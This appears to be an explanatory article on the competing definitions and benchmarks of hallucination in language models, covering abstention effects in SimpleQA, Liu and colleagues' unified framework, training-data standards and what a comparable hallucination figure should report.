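In OpenAI's SimpleQA results from September 2025, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave fewer wrong answers than the older o4-mini, but this seems to be mostly because it declined to answer questions it would have gotten wrong. Per 100 questions, wrong answers fell from 75 to 26, a 65% reduction, while correct answers fell from 24 to 22 and unanswered questions rose from 1 to 52. Among the questions each model attempted, the error rate fell from 76% to 54%, a reduction of less than 30%.

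Both figures are correct, and the improvement is real. If o4-mini had attempted only 48 questions, chosen at random, it would have answered about 12 correctly, far fewer than the newer model's 22. But anyone who saw only the larger reduction might not realize that the newer model answered no more questions correctly than o4-mini did.

Anthropic's statement that Claude Mythos 5.1 "hallucinates less than previously released models" is about models misreporting their inputs. The table above counts answers to factual questions, so the statement doesn't fit any of its rows.

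Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than its predecessor, the opposite of the change in gpt-5-thinking-mini, so its share of wrong answers rose. Its score for right answers minus wrong ones would also have risen if it gained more right answers than wrong ones. The same change could therefore count as more hallucination or as better performance, depending on the measure.

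## Proposals for a stable definition

Some researchers have responded to the conflicting definitions by looking for one general enough to cover every task. Others propose setting a single reference standard, or giving up on a shared definition and naming errors more precisely.

### Additions and omissions

In *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (2024), Kees van Deemter argued that researchers were still unclear about important aspects of evaluating generated text. Van Deemter examined existing classifications of hallucination and omission in systems that write text from data, and proposed a logic-based synthesis.

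Logic can separate what a summary adds from what it omits. A summary of the article about the Tarrow Bridge adds nothing if the article entails it, and omits nothing if it also entails the article. "The Tarrow Bridge reopened on Monday" adds nothing, but it omits the repairs and the date of construction, as a short summary must. "The Tarrow Bridge, which crosses the River Wen, reopened on Monday" adds the name of the river and still omits those details. The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" describe only what a summary gets wrong or adds, not what it omits.

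Omissions matter because cutting words can create an unsupported statement, as when "the bridge reopened to cyclists" becomes "the bridge reopened". In *HALoGEN*, a benchmark of nine tasks, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) examined 100 unsupported statements from simplified texts. Insertions and substitutions were each involved in 49% of them, and deletions in 7%.

Van Deemter concluded that all current thinking about hallucination still had limitations. Logic can't determine which text or set of facts to compare an output with, and most definitions since 2020 differ on this point.

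### A definition with adjustable settings

Liu and colleagues published a unified definition in December 2025 and revised it the following June. An evaluator who uses it has to specify four things:

- The reference world, W, is whatever counts as true for the task, such as an article, a database or a game of chess. Formally, it consists of possible states, possible histories of interaction, and rules about which combinations are allowed.
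- The view, V, is the part of that world the model can see. A model that summarizes an article sees all of it, while a model that answers from memory sees none of the records that will decide whether it is right.
- The conflict policy, P, determines which source wins when sources disagree.
- The truth function, T, labels each claim true, false or unknown, given the world and the policy.

An output y, written in response to an input x, hallucinates if at least one of its claims is false:

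y hallucinates ⇔ T(x, c) = false for at least one claim c in y

In one example, an article reports that TechCorp had revenue of $2.1 billion, below the $2.3 billion analysts had expected. The article is the reference world, the model is given all of it, and no outside knowledge can override it. The model's summary states that TechCorp exceeded expectations with revenue of $2.1 billion. This is a hallucination because, although the amount is correct, the claim about expectations contradicts the article.

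Whether a summary hallucinates when it corrects the Tarrow Bridge's date to 1912 still depends on the choice of W. The definition helps because two researchers who had written down their settings would see at once that they disagreed about W.

### The river that the article does not mention

A claim that the source neither supports nor rules out is a harder test. The table applies the truth function to four claims about the bridge, which actually crosses the River Wen.

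| Claim | Article as world, silence means unknown | Article as world, silence means no | Real world |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The repairs took three years." | False | False | False |
| "The bridge dates from 1912." | False | False | True |
| "The bridge crosses the River Wen." | Unknown | False | True |
| "The bridge crosses no river." | Unknown | True | False |

In the second column, a summary that adds the River Wen is not a hallucination, because only false claims count. Liu and colleagues intend this result, and write that evaluators should mark a claim they can't evaluate as unknown or ambiguous rather than automatically treat it as a hallucination.

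But this rule excludes most of what Maynez and colleagues' annotators marked as hallucination in 2020. They found hallucinations in 73.1% of BERTS2S summaries. The entailment classifier labelled only 20.4% of the model's summaries contradictory, which is a rough guide to how many would still count.

The additions count again if the evaluator assumes that the article is complete, so that anything it doesn't mention is false. Liu and colleagues describe the TechCorp article as "a complete and authoritative description of the events". If they mean this literally, the mention of the River Wen becomes false, and the rate for BERTS2S could rise from around 20% back towards 73% for the same summaries.

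It is odd to assume that a news story is complete and that anything it leaves out is false. The assumption is reasonable for a railway timetable, which should list every train, but no journalist tries to list every fact about a bridge. If the story doesn't mention the river, the assumption also makes "The bridge crosses no river" count as true, so a summary could add this false claim without penalty.

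An evaluator could avoid the problem by reading each sentence of a summary as a claim about what the article says. If the article doesn't say what the bridge crosses, then "The article reports that the bridge crosses the River Wen" is false, and so is "The article reports that the bridge crosses no river." Alternatively, the evaluator could count every claim that isn't true as a hallucination, including claims whose truth is unknown. Liu and colleagues present earlier definitions as special cases of their own, but this works for the 2020 definition only if the evaluator makes one of these two choices.

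Unanswerable questions raise the same issue in the benchmark based on the definition. In *HalluWorld*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) tested models on grid-based games, chess, and records of software work in a Linux terminal. When the model can't see enough to answer a question, it should say it can't tell, and a definite answer counts as a hallucination. In the terminal tests, GPT-5.5 and o3 each failed 23.1% of these questions.

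A correct guess about a file the model hasn't seen would presumably still fail. This is consistent with the formula only if the evaluator treats a definite answer as including the claim that the visible evidence settles the question.

The formula also conflicts with part of Liu and colleagues' explanation of it. They restrict hallucination to errors in a model's picture of the world, and exclude cases where a model is uncertain but answers confidently because training rewarded confident answers. The formula depends only on the claims in an output, so it can't distinguish these cases. Elsewhere in the paper, they accept that a model with "an excellent latent world model" can hallucinate by being overconfident.

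### What counts as a claim

Liu and colleagues let each evaluator decide how to divide an output into claims. This choice can affect whether the output counts as a hallucination, as several cases collected by the computer scientist Ehud Reiter show. His blog post *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (2025) quotes a basketball report in which Marc Gasol scored 18 points, "leading the Grizzlies", and Isaiah Thomas "added 15". Thomas did score 15 points, but for the other team. Every literal claim about Thomas is true, so the report contains a hallucination only if the evaluator also extracts the implied claim that he played for the Grizzlies. Reiter would count it as a hallucination because it leads readers to believe something untrue.

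Another case is a medical summary that says a patient has no family history of bowel problems and that the patient's father had colon cancer. These claims can't both be true, but if the record of the consultation mentions neither, an evaluator who checks them one at a time will label each unknown, and the summary passes. The evaluator would catch the error only by treating the pair as a single claim.

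Vague words cause a different problem. Reiter asks whether calling a tourist attraction 10 kilometers away "close" is a hallucination. The distance is known exactly and only the meaning of "close" is in doubt, so "unknown" is the wrong label.

The rule that one false claim is enough also penalizes length. Suppose each claim a model makes has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others. An answer with five claims then has a 9.6% chance of containing at least one false claim, and an answer with 50 claims has a 64% chance. The rule also ignores severity. A medical summary that wrongly reports that the patient was vomiting may lead to the wrong treatment. Reiter notes that the same mistake about the patient's wife would probably do no harm, but the formula counts both mistakes the same way.

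Liu and colleagues exclude statements like "X is likely true" from their framework unless the model gives a testable probability. A model that put "probably" before every statement would therefore never hallucinate under their definition. Evaluators would need to measure hedging separately, much as Kim and colleagues do with expressed uncertainty.

### Training data as the only standard

For output with no source document, the 2025 definition by Bang and colleagues would replace most of these settings with a fixed standard, the model's training data. This is appealing because nobody has to decide what is true. In principle, two people who disagreed about a historical event could still agree on whether the training texts supported a statement about it.

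In practice, outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 AI developers on 100 indicators of openness. The average score was 41, down 17 points in a year, and companies tended to score poorly on the training data indicators.

Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a substitute for a model's training data, but it covers only a tiny part of that data. Brunello (2026), in *Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, puts all of Wikipedia at about 6.3 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). OLMo 2 32B, a model whose developers have published its training data, was trained on 4.6 trillion tokens, so Wikipedia would be about 0.14% of the total.

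Even when training data are open, someone has to judge whether a matching document supports a claim. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) describe a system that searches all 3.2 billion of OLMo's training documents for exact matches with a response in about 4.5 seconds. They warn that users should not read a match as supporting evidence. The words "the bridge crosses the River Wen" might come from a novel or from a sentence that goes on to deny them. The search would also miss a document that supported the claim in different words.

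Ravichander and colleagues had this problem with software packages that models had made up. Of the eight models in that part of their study, only OLMo had public training data. It named 73 packages that aren't in Python's official package index, and 28 of those names (38%) appeared in its training data. The researchers looked at a few such names for each model and found that some belonged to files within individual projects, some to withdrawn packages, and some to programs in other programming languages.

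Those documents show that somebody once used the name, but not that a user can install the package. If the name's appearance in a document counts as support, more than a third of OLMo's invented packages are not hallucinations in the 2025 sense. If it doesn't, someone has to interpret the documents, and people can disagree about the interpretation too.

Training data also contain contradictions. Ravichander and colleagues give the example of a collection with accurate news reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy websites that claim he was born in Kenya. Bang and colleagues exempt any statement that some part of the training data supports, so neither answer would be a hallucination. They accept this for controversial statements, but the exemption also covers plain falsehoods. A developer could lower a model's hallucination rate by adding false documents to its training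 data.

The standard is more useful to developers, who can search their own data. If a model copied a wrong answer from a bad document, they need to clean the data, but if it answered wrongly despite a correct document, they need a different fix. Ravichander and colleagues often found the second problem when models named the wrong college for a US senator.

Brunello instead argues that, since nobody can map precisely what a model has learned, researchers have to check its answers only against a source text that they control and treat as true. This works for summaries and for answers based on retrieved documents, but it provides no way to judge the many answers that people request without supplying a document.

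### Narrower names and separate definitions

A more radical option is to report specific errors instead of hallucinations. Ravichander and colleagues partly did this for summaries. Of 100 unsupported statements from the better models' summaries, they found that 83% came from mishandling the article and 17% from adding an outside fact. They then sorted the first group by what was wrong, such as a person or thing, a relation, or a circumstance like a time or place. A developer learns more from "wrong person" than from "intrinsic hallucination", and is much less likely to misunderstand it.

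Narrower names can still change their meaning, as "context-conflicting" and "confabulation" already have. A written test with examples keeps a category's meaning stable, whatever the category is called.

Liu and colleagues consider it unrealistic to ban or entirely replace a word as entrenched as "hallucination". They are probably right about the public, but researchers can still use the word in a paper's title and report counts for narrower categories in its results. Kim and colleagues recommend much the same.

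Researchers who work on summaries, factual questions and software agents have made progress with their own measures and remedies without agreeing on what hallucination is, so some might see no need for a shared definition. Liu and colleagues reply that a common framework helps predict which remedies will transfer. Retrieval changes a model's input, so it helps when the reference world consists of documents, but they argue that it helps much less when the reference world is the state of a running program. The framework also explains how a model can become more faithful in its summaries while getting more facts wrong, since the tests for faithfulness and factual accuracy use different reference worlds.

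This is a good reply to anyone who compares results across tasks. It is weaker for a team that evaluates only summaries, because that team needs a precise definition for summaries and would gain little from one that also covered tasks such as chess.

The *HalluWorld* results also partly support separate measures, because the benchmark's tests ranked models differently despite sharing a definition, as did those in HalluLens. With extended reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.6 hallucinated slightly less than o4-mini in the grid-based games (6.4% against 7.4%) but far more in chess (24.7% against 5.7%).

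### What a comparable figure has to state

Liu and colleagues ask what researchers are measuring when they report that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%". They want benchmark designers to state the reference world, the view, the conflict policy and how they extract claims. Readers also need to know the denominator, the number of abstentions and the judge. The table gives these details for an invented study of news summaries.

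| What to state | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Reference standard | The news article |
| What the model could see | The whole article, without web search |
| Which source wins in a conflict | The article, even if it is wrong |
| Claims the source doesn't settle | Count as hallucinations, even if true |
| Unit | A summary with at least one unsupported claim |
| Denominator | All 1,000 articles |
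| Tasks the model declined | None, before or after |
| Judge | Three annotators, majority vote, with their agreement |
| Counts | 200 summaries before, 120 after |

The researchers could fit the most important details into one sentence: "On 1,000 news articles, the number of summaries with at least one claim the article does not support fell from 200 to 120, and the model declined no articles." Another group could compare its method with this result if it used the same articles and a similar judge.

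For longer outputs, researchers should also explain how they average. Suppose one response has two claims and another has 20, and each has one unsupported claim. The average of the two responses' rates is 27.5%, but only 9.1% of all the claims are unsupported. *HALoGEN* averages the responses' rates, which gives a short response as much weight as a long one.

Ravichander and colleagues also report how often each model responds, separately from how often it hallucinates when it does. Their test of scientific references shows why both numbers are needed. It asks for references that support false claims, so the best reply is usually to decline. Alpaca 7B, a small model, gave references for only 3% of the prompts, but 72% of the titles it gave were invented.

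Researchers can make a result useful to people with other definitions by publishing a label for each claim: supported by the source, contradicted by it, or neither. In the invented study, suppose 50 of the original 200 summaries contradicted the article and 150 only added to it. Afterwards, 55 contradicted it and 65 only added to it. The 40% reduction is correct, but a reader using the 2022 sense could see from the labels that the number of summaries with an intrinsic hallucination had risen by 10%.
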